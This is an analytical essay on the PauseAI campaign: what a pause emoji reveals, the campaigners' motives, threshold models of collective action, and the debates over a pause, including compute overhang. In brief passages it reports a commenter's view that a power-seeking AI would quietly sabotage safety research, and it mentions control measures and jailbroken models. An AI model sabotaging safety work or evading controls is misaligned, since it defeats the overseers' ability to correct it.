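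Now suppose managers disapprove of the emoji. Half of the firm backers who would have shown it decide not to, and so do nine in ten of the others, who care less about a pause. That leaves 60 firm backers and 7 others, so the chance that someone showing the emoji is a firm backer rises to 90%.

| | Backers who show it | Others who show it | Emojis in the firm | Chance that a bearer is a firm backer |
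|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 120 of 300 (40%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 190 | 63% |
| A price that mostly deters the others | 60 of 300 (20%) | 7 of 700 (1%) | 67 | 90% |
| A price that deters both groups equally | 60 of 300 (20%) | 35 of 700 (5%) | 95 | 63% |

How informative the emoji is depends on how much more likely backers of a pause are to show it than other people are. Backers are four times as likely to show it in the first and third rows, and twenty times as likely in the second. A deterrent that halves the display rate in both groups, as in the third row, therefore leaves each emoji exactly as informative as before.

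The personal downside of displaying the emoji also hides support. In the second row, each emoji is stronger evidence of support, but a colleague sees only 67 of them in a firm where 300 people want a pause. A missing emoji is weak evidence of a person's views. Among the 933 people without one, 240 (26%) still want a pause, only slightly below the 30% in the whole firm.

The result also depends on the assumed starting figure of 30%, which is plausible for some communities. A commenter under *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes a survey in which 26% of the forum's users wanted to pause AI now in some form and another 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. But in a firm where only 5% of people firmly backed a pause, seeing the free emoji on someone's profile would raise the chance that they were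 a firm backer to just 17%.

People learn almost nothing from the emoji in the documented cases, the profiles of PauseAI US and its leader, Elmore, because the group's name already makes their position clear. They would learn much more from seeing it on the profile of an engineer at an AI company, who has more to lose by showing it and whose opinion they could not have guessed.

### A belief or a badge?

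Readers can take the emoji as a sign of what a person thinks or as a badge of the person's group. In the first case, they learn that the person wants a pause and probably considers the danger grave. A commenter on another EA Forum post, *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask*, similarly argues that asking for a pause shows people are extremely serious about the risk, and that it is hard to convince the public of the risk without asking for one.

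A reader who treats the emoji this way has no reason to judge a supporter's arguments differently on unrelated topics such as tax policy. On AI, the reader may expect a supporter to pick evidence that favours a pause, and so discount that evidence a little. But the reader should give extra weight to a supporter who says a new model is safer than people feared, since a supporter wouldn't be expected to say that.

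If readers take the emoji as a sign of group membership, their reaction depends on which side they are on. Rogers and Jones describe experiments in which people readily backed a policy that contradicted their own ideology once they heard that their party had written it. By analogy, fellow supporters would accept weak arguments from someone with a pause emoji and accelerationists would dismiss good ones, perhaps even on subjects unrelated to AI.

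Many people use their profiles to show which group they belong to. *Is change the only constant?* (2019) found 1,164 cases during India's 2019 election in which users boasted in their profiles that a famous political account followed them, a claim more about standing in a group than about any policy. Tucker and Jones (2023), in *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence*, found that American Twitter users who listed their pronouns tended to have ties to one another. This is consistent with pronouns serving as a group badge, but people who merely share an opinion also tend to follow each other. *Expressing One's Identity Online* (2025) compared how left-leaning and right-leaning users in EU countries present political issues in their bios. Where the two sides differed more, as in Germany and Spain, people also perceived more political conflict, though the bios may reflect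 that conflict without adding to it.

Someone who displays a pause emoji may also have to answer for what other supporters of a pause do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argues that whatever PauseAI does will reflect on PauseAI US, and vice versa, however often the two insist they are separate. PauseAI has since withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, according to the title of a later LessWrong post, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. A pause emoji doesn't show which of the two groups, if either, a person supports.

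Displaying a pause emoji can also change the person who displays it. Rogers and Jones distinguish between someone who mostly eats plants and someone who identifies as a vegetarian, and expect the second to be much less flexible about what they eat. Someone who comes to see supporting a pause as part of their identity may likewise find it harder to change their mind if the evidence changes. That could make them a more dependable volunteer, but it would also give opponents some reason to doubt that they can be persuaded.

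A fairly simple experiment could help separate the two readings. Researchers would show people the same posts, some openly in favour of a pause and some about unrelated subjects, and add the emoji to the author's name at random. If readers treat the emoji only as information about a belief, it should have little effect on how they rate either kind of post, because the first already states the belief and the second is unrelated to it. If they treat it as a badge, supporters of a pause should rate both kinds higher when the emoji appears, and accelerationists should rate both lower.

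## Why do people declare their support in public?

Several of the campaign's organisers knew about the danger for years before they acted. Joep Meindertsma had been thinking about AI safety for about seven years when he founded PauseAI, and Holly Elmore had heard the arguments through effective altruism for about ten. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI in Germany, first considered superintelligence as a student ten or twelve years ago. Meindertsma and Schmidt acted when AI improved so quickly that the danger no longer seemed remote, and Elmore acted when polls suggested that the public would listen. None of them says that a new argument changed their mind.

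### Fear and grief

Meindertsma describes how his view of AI risk changed in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. For years he had found the risk interesting but abstract, a problem that would not affect his family or friends and that somebody else would fix. Around the release of GPT-4, he began to believe that the danger could come soon, and he cried every few days for about two months. He compares this to the grief of someone who has just been diagnosed with a dangerous illness, and says he felt more sad than anxious.

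Schmidt had also left the problem to others. According to *PauseAI* (2026), in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, he had expected superintelligence in fifty years at the earliest and thought nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control. Then ChatGPT came out, followed by AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. This was progress in his own field, as he was working on a doctorate in bioinformatics. He gave up the doctorate to campaign full time. In Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a German radio report, he warned that humanity's prospects are poor if any technology becomes smarter and more powerful than all humans.

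He still uses AI. During an interview for Berliner Zeitung's *Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein*, he set a team of AI agents to compile a database of Berlin's journalists. This is consistent with PauseAI's proposal, which would leave most existing systems in use.

Marchers in London in November 2026 spoke more about humanity in general than about themselves. Yeni Şafak reports that one of them, Chris, conceded twice that his fears sounded like science fiction and pointed to experts who gave the same warning. He and another marcher, Josh, marched in public but gave the reporter only their first names.

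### Duty, and the lack of anyone else

Elmore gives a moral reason in *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile. "Deep in my bones I feel it is my duty" to protect sentient creatures, she writes, including animals, whose safety she thinks also depends on AI. But she also says that after the pause letter she saw something useful that nobody was trying.

She explains this at more length in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024. People in AI safety had long avoided public campaigning because they expected the public not to understand and politicians to think them crazy. The polls that followed the letter showed strong support for regulating AI, and Elmore concluded that the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without seeming extreme, had moved. She expected her colleagues to take the opportunity, but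 they were less keen than she had hoped, so she organised a protest herself outside Meta's San Francisco office. About 25 people came.

If a good campaign group had already existed, a sense of duty alone would not have led her to start another. Schmidt, similarly, had assumed that others would deal with the problem, then found that few people were even interested.

### Technical work may come too late

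In *Why I'm doing PauseAI*, posted on the EA Forum on 30 April 2024, Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British chapter explained why he campaigns as well as doing safety research. He argued that few people were trying to prevent the creation of GPT-6 and that few alignment researchers expected to have robust solutions by the time its training began, so he proposed mass protest as the backup plan.

Will Petillo, a former video game programmer, tried technical work first. In an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, recorded in May 2025, he says he started building a tool to let anyone test whether an algorithm behaves safely in a simple game world. He also interviewed other volunteers about their ideas for alignment, which he found more serious than the leading companies' plan. He understood that plan as developing AI until it could do the alignment research itself. But he decided that a better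 idea would make no difference if a worse one got all the money. He now spends most of his time welcoming new volunteers to PauseAI.

PauseAI's *Take action* similarly advises people just starting out in alignment to consider campaigning, unless they are extremely skilled or have had a significant new insight. PauseAI argues that without a pause, they won't have time to build a useful research career. This advice assumes that dangerous systems are only a few years away and that campaigners can win a pause faster than researchers can make progress, but international treaties often take years to negotiate.

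### Company

Meindertsma was lonely as well as sad. The more he thought about AI, the more he felt that "everybody around me was crazy". Some of the people he told dismissed the danger as science fiction. Others said they did not want to think about it, or that it would not matter because everyone would be dead.

He suspects that people deny the danger partly because they see no way to protect themselves. He told Clearer Thinking that they may be more likely to believe the bad news if they also hear what they can do about it. On this view, some people become convinced because they have joined.

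At first, PauseAI offered its members company but little to do. When Petillo arrived, about six months after it began, the group was a chat server where Meindertsma did most of the work and the others mainly talked and offered moral support. Petillo had grown tired of programming, and he says working with people suited him better. He joined to argue, because he feared protests would backfire, and stayed because the organisers had thought about this more carefully than he expected.

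### Why did people sign the 2023 letter?

The organisers are unusual, and we can learn little from their stories about the thousands of people who only signed a letter. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of those people. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (a 26% response rate). They spoke to 21 people, and others answered in writing. The participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

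Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Struckman and Kupiec report, without giving a number, that a large majority also did not expect the apocalyptic outcome they thought parts of the letter warned about. Many did worry about the more ordinary risks it raised, such as propaganda and lost jobs. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." Other signatories disagreed with much of the letter.

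| Signatory | View of the letter or the pause | Reason for signing |
|---|---|---|
| Moshe Vardi, computer scientist | "Disagreed with almost every line" | Technology leaders were saying in public that AI is too important to leave to the free market |
| Ricardo Baeza-Yates, computer scientist | Wrong request, for the wrong reasons | The famous names gave it a chance of public impact |
| Alessandro Perilli, technology executive | Did not expect a pause | Attention from the press and regulators |
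| Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics | A thousand signatures would not make a difference | Regulators could |
| Peter Reiner, professor who works on neuroethics | A pause would be wise | It gave companies some cover for being cautious |
| James Koppel, software engineer | Feared extinction | To persuade even one more person to take the risk seriously |

Most interviewees mentioned jobs. Several worried about misinformation, and about criminals who could now write better phishing emails or clone a voice to fake a kidnapping. Winfield was angry about badly paid content moderators who get no psychological support. Very few raised AI's energy use, which became a common theme at the 2026 marches.

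The signatories also disagreed about whether the letter could influence AI companies. Reiner believed it had probably slowed them down, though he admitted nobody could know. Perilli doubted that anyone with a chance of being first to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in the way.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, and it has not been peer reviewed. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. The Future of Life Institute had approached many of the early signatories personally, so they may differ from members of the public who signed later. The interviews took place after weeks of argument about the letter, when some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from its most controversial parts. Even so, Vardi and Baeza-Yates disagreed so strongly on the record that a signature clearly isn't proof of support for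 a pause.

Even supporters who fear extinction disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koppel thinks nobody should build more powerful AI if there is even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity. Meindertsma argued in 2024 for stopping immediately because he thought the next training run had a more than 1% chance of creating a dangerous system, though not necessarily one that would kill everyone. In *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*, a comment thread under his post, Miller wrote that he would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits. That was roughly his guess for GPT-5, so he would have been content to see OpenAI release it and then pause. Another commenter called this "wild", because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

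### Telling others that they are not alone

Many signatories wanted to influence what other people thought and did. One way to do that is to show people who already agree that they are not alone. Elmore told The Inside View that many organisations do not oppose PauseAI, though people assume they do. Their staff tell her so in private, but some also complain that her confrontational approach could damage another group's good relationship with AI companies.

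The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where social pressure leads people to misrepresent in public what they privately want. Someone who favours a pause but tells colleagues it is a silly idea is falsifying a preference. Keeping quiet may have much the same effect, since colleagues will probably assume that a person who says nothing doesn't support a pause. If enough people do this, each may conclude that hardly anyone else agrees and go on hiding their opinion. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

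The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. In his model, everyone has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. Suppose 100 people privately want a pause, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 declares support first, which leads the person with threshold 1 to declare. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to do the same, and so on until all 100 have declared.

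If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still declares support, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Only one person out of 100 declares support, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51 and everyone wants a pause just as much as before.

More generally, let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. Once k people have declared, the total rises to N(k), and it stops rising when N(k) = k. N(1) is 2 in the first group, so the total keeps rising after the first person declares, but N(1) is 1 in the second group, so the total stays at one.

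An early declaration can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose that in the second group the person with threshold 5 decides to speak up whatever the others do. Two people have now declared, which is enough for the two with threshold 2. Those four are enough for the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and eventually all 100 join. But this works only if the thresholds are close together. If everyone else were waiting for at least twenty people, two declarations would not lead anyone else to join.

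Meindertsma and Elmore behaved like people with a threshold close to zero, who need almost no one else to act first. Elmore has met people with much higher thresholds, who find protests embarrassing and think a poorly attended event makes the cause look weak. She replies that all her events started small and grew. PauseAI's rallies in Berlin grew from about 30 people in September 2026 to about 90 in early November, though the second figure is the group's own count. Some of the newcomers may have come because others had gone first, but alarming news could have produced the same increase.

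The model also assumes that people can see how many others have joined. A signature, a march or an emoji adds to that number, but private encouragement to Elmore doesn't. Nobody seems to have measured the thresholds of people who privately favour a pause, so it is unclear how many would speak up if they saw more support.

Politicians may have thresholds too. Petillo told Into AI Safety that one of PauseAI's lobbyists in Washington often found policymakers sympathetic but slow to act, because they wanted to know voters would support them. One policymaker said that ten letters from constituents in a week would shift their position. A state-level representative told Petillo something similar. Ten letters is a small target for a campaign, although neither politician promised to do anything specific and Petillo's account of the first conversation is second-hand.

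### Speaking without hedging

PauseAI tells supporters to be bold about the danger and to avoid hedges and caveats by default. Supporters can put caveats in footnotes or give them when questioned. The group wants this partly for accuracy, since people who are very worried should sound that way. Elmore worries that outsiders find it hard to believe AI is so dangerous when many of the people warning about it work for the companies that build it. She asks her listeners to imagine climate activists partying with oil executives and dating them.

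But a bold claim can go too far, as Meindertsma's interview with Clearer Thinking shows. He said that current AI systems are "provably not safe", and Greenberg asked whether anyone had actually proved it. Meindertsma explained that users had got almost every large language model to break its own rules. That proves the safeguards are unreliable, but not that the systems could cause a catastrophe. He also admitted that he did not know exactly how to define "provably safe" AI, or whether anyone could build it. He followed the group's advice to give caveats when questioned, but someone who reads the same claim on a placard can't question him.

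One commenter in the *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing* thread thinks emotional campaigning does lasting damage. The commenter argues that it favours whoever is best at telling stories, whereas careful discussion gives true claims an advantage. The commenter adds that emotional campaigning attracts a different kind of member, and that those members will later choose the movement's methods. The main example is environmentalists, who have had huge successes but have also harmed their own cause by opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

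Miller replied that careful argument often fails. Experts made thoughtful cases for pandemic preparation before Covid and governments did little, so he thought an emotional, less accurate mass movement would probably have helped. He believed only emotional appeals persuade large numbers of people, though he told the commenter he was quite uncertain how far a movement should compromise on accuracy to grow. He was also less worried about the message being distorted, because PauseAI's policy is in its name. In his view, leaders can honestly say they care most about extinction and still work with artists who have lost income to AI. Nearly two years later, his chapter organised a march with Pull the Plug, which focuses mainly on current harms, and Miller described its organisers as "very sincere and good to work with".

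The name protects less than Miller suggests, since people who want a pause disagree about what should stop and for how long. The advice would also be easier to defend if it distinguished feelings from probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can honestly say, without a caveat, "I'm frightened that AI could kill everyone," but if they say that AI *will* kill everyone, they are claiming something they don't believe.

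### Is it virtue signalling?

Virtue signalling means expressing a moral opinion mainly to impress other people. Someone can do this and still believe what they say, so it is not the same as lying. The two motives should still lead to different behaviour. People who mainly want approval would probably join once the cause was popular among their friends, choose the easiest ways to help, and avoid saying anything that might annoy other supporters. People driven by conviction would be more likely to act when their friends disapproved, to give up something valuable, and to help when nobody was watching.

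By these standards the organisers look sincere. Only seven people took part in PauseAI's first protest, so Meindertsma had very few people to impress. Elmore went ahead although the people she had worked with were unenthusiastic. Schmidt gave up his doctorate, a sacrifice that suggests he was sincere. Miller's willingness to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is unlikely to have impressed people who think any such risk is outrageous.

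Petillo admits that his motives were more mixed. He wanted something interesting to do at a time when he could no longer concentrate on code. That is a personal benefit, but it has little to do with looking virtuous.

The letter's signatories are harder to judge. Signing took little effort and put their names on the same list as some of the most famous people in technology. Baeza-Yates publicly endorsed a request he thought was wrong, which could count as falsifying a preference. But he and Vardi also criticised the letter under their own names, which was unlikely to win its supporters' approval. Their explanation, that they wanted to draw attention to AI's dangers, fits their actions better than a desire for approval does.

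All of this evidence is self-reported, often to sympathetic listeners. For example, Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Elmore, later organised marches himself. Sacrifices can also earn admiration within a campaign, even when a person loses friends outside it. The organisers are the people who stayed, so their accounts are a poor guide to the motives of someone who added a pause emoji during a week of bad news and did nothing else. To learn about those people, researchers could compare what they post with what they do in private, such as donating anonymously or writing to a politician without mentioning it online.

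## Why do many AI safety researchers keep their distance from pause groups?

In 2025 a computer science student asked on LessWrong why hardly anyone in AI safety urges others to support PauseAI, even though many want AI development to slow down and some, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, say so loudly. The student thought that either these people should back the group publicly or the group should change until they could.

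Some people who replied did not want a pause, or did not want one yet. Others wanted one but would not support PauseAI. One pointed out that any organisation has to choose its demands, priorities and tone, and that each choice alienates some of the people who like the general idea. PauseAI could therefore have fewer supporters than the idea of a pause, even if it has done nothing wrong.

There is rough evidence of a gap between support for a pause and funding for pause groups. A commenter quoted an EA Forum survey in which 39% of users wanted either a pause now or no AGI ever. Yet PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026). But not all Forum users are safety researchers, and people who favour a pause may prefer to give elsewhere.

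### The AI Pause Debate

Most of the objections to the policy itself go back to September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the EA Forum. Eleven people agreed to take part as individuals. *Debate series* lists staff of MIRI, Redwood Research and Epoch AI among them, along with an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. Scott Alexander wrote in his summary for Astral Codex Ten that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. Many of the participants had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend that pause.

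The sharpest opponent was Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argued that a worldwide pause was very unlikely to happen, and that it would be harmful if it did because whatever global body enforced it might become a permanent tyranny.

In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI at 1–2%, and the risk of tyranny if a global pause succeeded at roughly 30–40%. On those figures, even a pause that eliminated the first risk would add far more risk than it removed. David Manheim, who had written the debate's overview of how a pause could work, replied that people had made the same prediction about controls on nuclear weapons, which had mostly worked without leading to a world dictatorship.

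Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he considered it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because when global treaties fail, it is normally because nobody signs them or they don't work. Someone who combined his 20% with Belrose's 30–40% would still reject the pause, so the disagreement depends as much on how a pause would be enforced as on how dangerous AI is. Alexander favoured only short, carefully designed pauses for a different reason. He thought a world that never built advanced AI had a better than even chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century, from engineered diseases among other things.

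Belrose and her critics also disagreed about how safety research makes progress. She argued that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no system remotely like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory that has aged badly, and that a pause would return them to that kind of work. She saw the training methods that made chatbots helpful and polite as real progress. One commenter answered that such training may only teach a model to play a nicer character, without giving it the goals its developers want. If so, several more years of the same research would not reduce the danger much, and the case for continuing to build larger models to study them would be weak.

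Holly Elmore urged effective altruists to take their case to the public as well as to companies and regulators. Readers gave Belrose's essay 141 points and Greg Colbourn's later call for a global stop 76, according to *AI Pause Debate*. Readers give points partly for good writing, so the scores are a poor measure of how many agreed. Afterward, Manheim thought that the participants mostly shared the same values but made different predictions.

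### Is it too early to ask?

A common objection is that calling for a pause uses up political capital, the limited goodwill that advisers and campaigners rely on when they make unwelcome requests. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, gave this as one reason for not signing the 2023 letter. He thinks society's willingness to pause is limited and that a pause will be far more valuable later, when the danger is closer. An early pause, especially a voluntary one, might rule out another. He would rather ask governments to develop the ability to supervise AI companies, and would be more sympathetic to a binding agreement among all the great powers.

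In the 2023 debate, Alexander described a version of this idea as a "surgical pause". The leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the most advanced models to experiment on, and resume just before their rivals caught up. If China were two years behind, the pause could last almost two years. But Alexander conceded that the developers might not be able to recognise the last safe moment or know how far behind their rivals were, and the pause works only if they can do both.

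Elmore rejects the assumption that society gets only one attempt at a pause. She argued on the EA Forum that a pause will become more popular as people become familiar with the idea, that nobody can reliably time a demand for one, and that anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking now.

By 2025 the objection was often blunter. One person replied to the student that a pause wasn't going to happen, so asking for it made people sound unreasonable and gave others an excuse to ignore their more modest proposals. This person preferred to persuade companies to adopt control measures, which are meant to limit the damage a model can do even if it has harmful goals. Another was glad somebody was keeping the idea alive in case of a disaster, but did not want to give up influence over current regulation for it.

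*Explaining the Joke*, a 2025 essay by a PauseAI volunteer, argues against waiting for a disaster. The public's reaction to a "warning shot", an undeniable failure of AI, will depend on the explanations and policies that people have prepared beforehand, according to the essay. Delay would also make AI harder to restrain, as it did with fossil fuels, because more of the economy would depend on it. The volunteer even defends a five-minute pause, provided it is international and enforced. So short a pause would achieve nothing in itself, but to get it, countries would have to negotiate an agreement, set up monitoring and accept some loss of sovereignty, and their voters would have to care enough to support it. Those arrangements would be useful for almost any later decision about AI.

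Waiting also assumes there will be a warning shot. A commenter on the student's question doubted there would be many, because an AI system seeking power would do better to sabotage safety research quietly inside a company than to attack anyone in public. The commenter meant this as a criticism of PauseAI, whose hopes depend partly on such events. But the same argument is an equally good reason not to save political capital for a crisis that may never become visible. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that some alarming failures become public, and PauseAI gained volunteers from it.

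Other critics object mainly to the word "pause". Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, writes that people who oppose new housing present themselves as affordable housing advocates or environmental campaigners, and ask only that new homes be affordable, popular with the neighbours and harmless to birds. Similarly, a campaigner could ask for safety tests demanding enough to slow AI companies down without ever using the word "pause". PauseAI's leaders answer that a mass movement needs one clear demand, that politicians find a precise demand harder to water down, and that policy organisations can make the gentler pitch.

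Shulman fears that political capital may run out with use, while Elmore expects it to grow, and neither offers much evidence. PauseAI's best example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with the group's position at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. This suggests that, in her case, campaigners had asked for too little rather than too much. But a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out that the American government had suddenly banned Anthropic's Fable model without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a movement behind them, but argued that one official can reverse such a decision as quickly as another made it, whereas a lasting international pause needs voters who will defend it.

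### What if only some developers stop?

Belrose expected a pause in some countries to push AI development into others. The least cautious researchers would work remotely for companies abroad, governments that had not joined the pause would invest heavily to get ahead, and illegal developers at home would rent foreign computers. The people who cared most about safety would obey the rules and fall behind. As the other countries caught up, pressure would grow to lift the pause whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem.

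Manheim called this a straw man. He wanted national rules immediately as a step towards an international agreement, and agreed that a temporary halt by one country or company would be ineffective and favour the least responsible. Belrose replied that calling a measure a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that anything follows it, and asked whether the partial pause would have been worse than none if the treaty never came. Neither could answer that without predicting how other governments would behave.

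One commenter offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody in the last 150 years had effectively banned a powerful technology that was profitable or militarily useful in the short term. Manheim suggested two counterexamples, human cloning and CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators, though he admitted that neither was an exact match. CFCs had affordable substitutes, and cloning was not yet a large business. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, and the United States and China both regard it as strategic.

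In a 2025 reply on LessWrong, one commenter objected that Donald Trump's administration would have to organise a treaty to stop the one technology in which the United States still had a clear economic lead. Another thought that a pause would probably bind only private companies, and that military laboratories would then overtake them within about three years. Any later treaty, in this commenter's view, would have to cover secret weapons research, which is much harder to inspect. The commenter also feared that a pause would move AI development underground, where safety researchers could not study it.

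A third wrote that many people in AI safety oppose PauseAI because it wants relatively responsible companies to stop on their own. That description is no longer accurate and may never have been. In 2026 da Rui and Fournes repeated that the group wants a treaty, "never a unilateral pause". The confusion is understandable, since PauseAI's proposal also urges individual countries to act immediately. The two leaders argue that the race with China is partly self-fulfilling, because each side speeds up when it hears that the other will never stop. They point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk and that a Chinese government framework now lists loss of control as a danger of AI. They also mention a report that Beijing plans to spend $295 billion on data centres, which is hard to reconcile with an interest in stopping.

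### The jump when a pause ends

AI improves partly because chips become better and more plentiful. A ban on large training runs does not stop that, so unused computing power builds up, which researchers call a compute overhang. When the ban ends, developers can use all of it at once, and testers may face a far more capable system without having studied any intermediate ones.

Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold every year and developers normally start a bigger one every three months. Each run is then about 1.5 times the size of the one before. If governments ban larger runs for a year while chip production continues, the first run after the pause can be five times the size of the last run before it. The table gives the size of the largest run, with the last one before the pause counted as 1.

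| Months since the pause began | No pause | One-year pause, then no limit | One-year pause, then a limit that doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 18 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| 21 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A gradual limit, as in the last column, avoids the fivefold jump. Developers never more than double the size of their largest run, and they return to the original trend a year after the pause ends. But governments must keep enforcing a limit for that year, while companies with idle chips lobby to remove it.

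Manheim agreed with Belrose that removing every limit at once would be dangerous, but said that nobody was proposing it. That was true of the plans in the debate, but the 2023 letter set no rules for what would follow its six-month pause. On the same assumptions, training runs could then have more than doubled in size in one step. Matthew Barnett, another participant, doubted that governments could manage a careful exit. He noted that some moratoria meant to be temporary have become permanent. He expected a very long pause either to collapse, releasing all the stored computing power at once, or to need increasingly harsh enforcement.

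The example probably overstates the jump. AI companies buy chips because they expect to use them, and many would order fewer during a pause. If computing power only doubled in that year, the first training run afterwards would be only twice as large. Algorithms might also improve more slowly without large models to test them on. A pause could also limit hardware. A commenter under a LessWrong post about activism disliked PauseAI's proposal because it concentrates on training, and wanted caps on the size of data centres and on worldwide production of AI chips. Such caps would prevent most of the overhang, but they would be a much larger intervention in the economy than a rule for a few AI companies.

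### Protest is embarrassing

One person who answered the student supports PauseAI US and did not object to the policy. This person defends the group in public but feels silly each time, because public protests have low status in AI safety, while machine learning research and long policy reports have high status.

Elmore is one of the most highly rated writers on the EA Forum, but she says she has met "snobby discouragement" there since she began campaigning, mostly from people who think advocacy isn't clever enough for effective altruists.

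The commenter from CeSIA suspected that PauseAI's main problem was its low reputation, since the Future of Life Institute had gathered far more support for its Statement on Superintelligence than PauseAI had for a similar text. The commenter also suggested that groups might do better if they didn't put their ultimate goal in their names. Fournes blamed a lack of money and contacts, noting that the institute spent $17 million in 2024. He also acknowledged that people such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground. Bengio signed the institute's statement, so his absence from PauseAI's lists doesn't show that he opposes PauseAI's aims.

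Fournes compares such caution with what he saw when he worked as a quantitative trader. Fund managers who lose money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep their clients, but those who lose money alone have no such excuse and lose their clients too. Saying nothing about a pause gives researchers similar protection, which they would give up by campaigning for one before it is respectable. If so, researchers should become less cautious as others speak up, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

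But embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation. A private donation would not hurt a researcher's status, yet PauseAI's small income suggests that few of its silent sympathisers have given much. Most of them probably also doubt that the group is effective, or think their money would do more good elsewhere.

### Jobs and access

Many safety researchers work, or hope to work, for the companies that a pause would stop. David Krueger, who suggested the one-sentence format of the 2023 statement on extinction, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. Access varies, and some company employees report having little more than academics do. But researchers who believe their careers depend on these companies have a reason not to march outside their offices.

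Critics go further and say that such jobs shape what people believe. A commenter under *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* accuses a significant part of effective altruism and AI safety of making excuses for the largest AI companies because they profit from those companies or have become the kind of people the companies hire. By contrast, the commenter says, few effective altruists start virus-engineering companies in order to contain viruses better than their competitors. Elmore also thinks that most of her colleagues' reasons for dismissing a pause are really about protecting their reputation with industry.

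Another EA Forum user offered her a more charitable explanation, that people disagree about a few uncertain questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how the public would receive a pause movement and how much safety work is possible inside a company. Both explanations predict that researchers at AI companies will be less likely to support a pause. Researchers who think they can make AI safe from the inside are more likely to take a company job and less likely to want a pause, even if the salary doesn't influence them. A better test would be to follow the same people over time and see whether their opinions change after they join or leave a company. Some employees began calling for a slower pace in 2026 while still in their jobs, so having a company job does not stop everyone from speaking up.

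Researchers who advise governments worry about keeping their access to policymakers. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks that AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He told Transformer (*The AI safety movement needs normies*, 2026) that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints about AI, from data centres to child safety, would stop campaigning on extinction risk. He does not mind if members of the public campaign on their own initiative, but he opposes a deliberate effort to build such a movement, which opponents could expose as artificial.

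Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, answered in the same article that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, that organised groups will shape the result, and that the law will leave out extinction if the people worried about it stay out of politics. Leicht and McCoy fear the same outcome but disagree about which course makes it more likely. PauseAI's experience gives Leicht some support. A director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much more about other problems with AI than about extinction, although volunteers there try to bring every conversation with a politician back to extinction.

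### The company that activists keep

In *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism*, a December 2024 LessWrong post, the writer Eneasz argues that PauseAI's activist style will make the public distrust AI safety by association. Eneasz shares PauseAI's goal and has found its members good and thoughtful, but claims that people increasingly connect activists with damaged artworks, blocked roads and lies about opponents. Eneasz stresses that PauseAI does none of this, but it does use activists' slogans and protests, and it encourages people to add a pause symbol to their online names.

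Eneasz gives no evidence that this has happened. One reader called the claim "huge if true", and another found the post too shallow to change anyone's mind. LessWrong's topic page on PauseAI lists the post with 16 points and Joseph Miller's explanation of why he campaigns for the group with 108.

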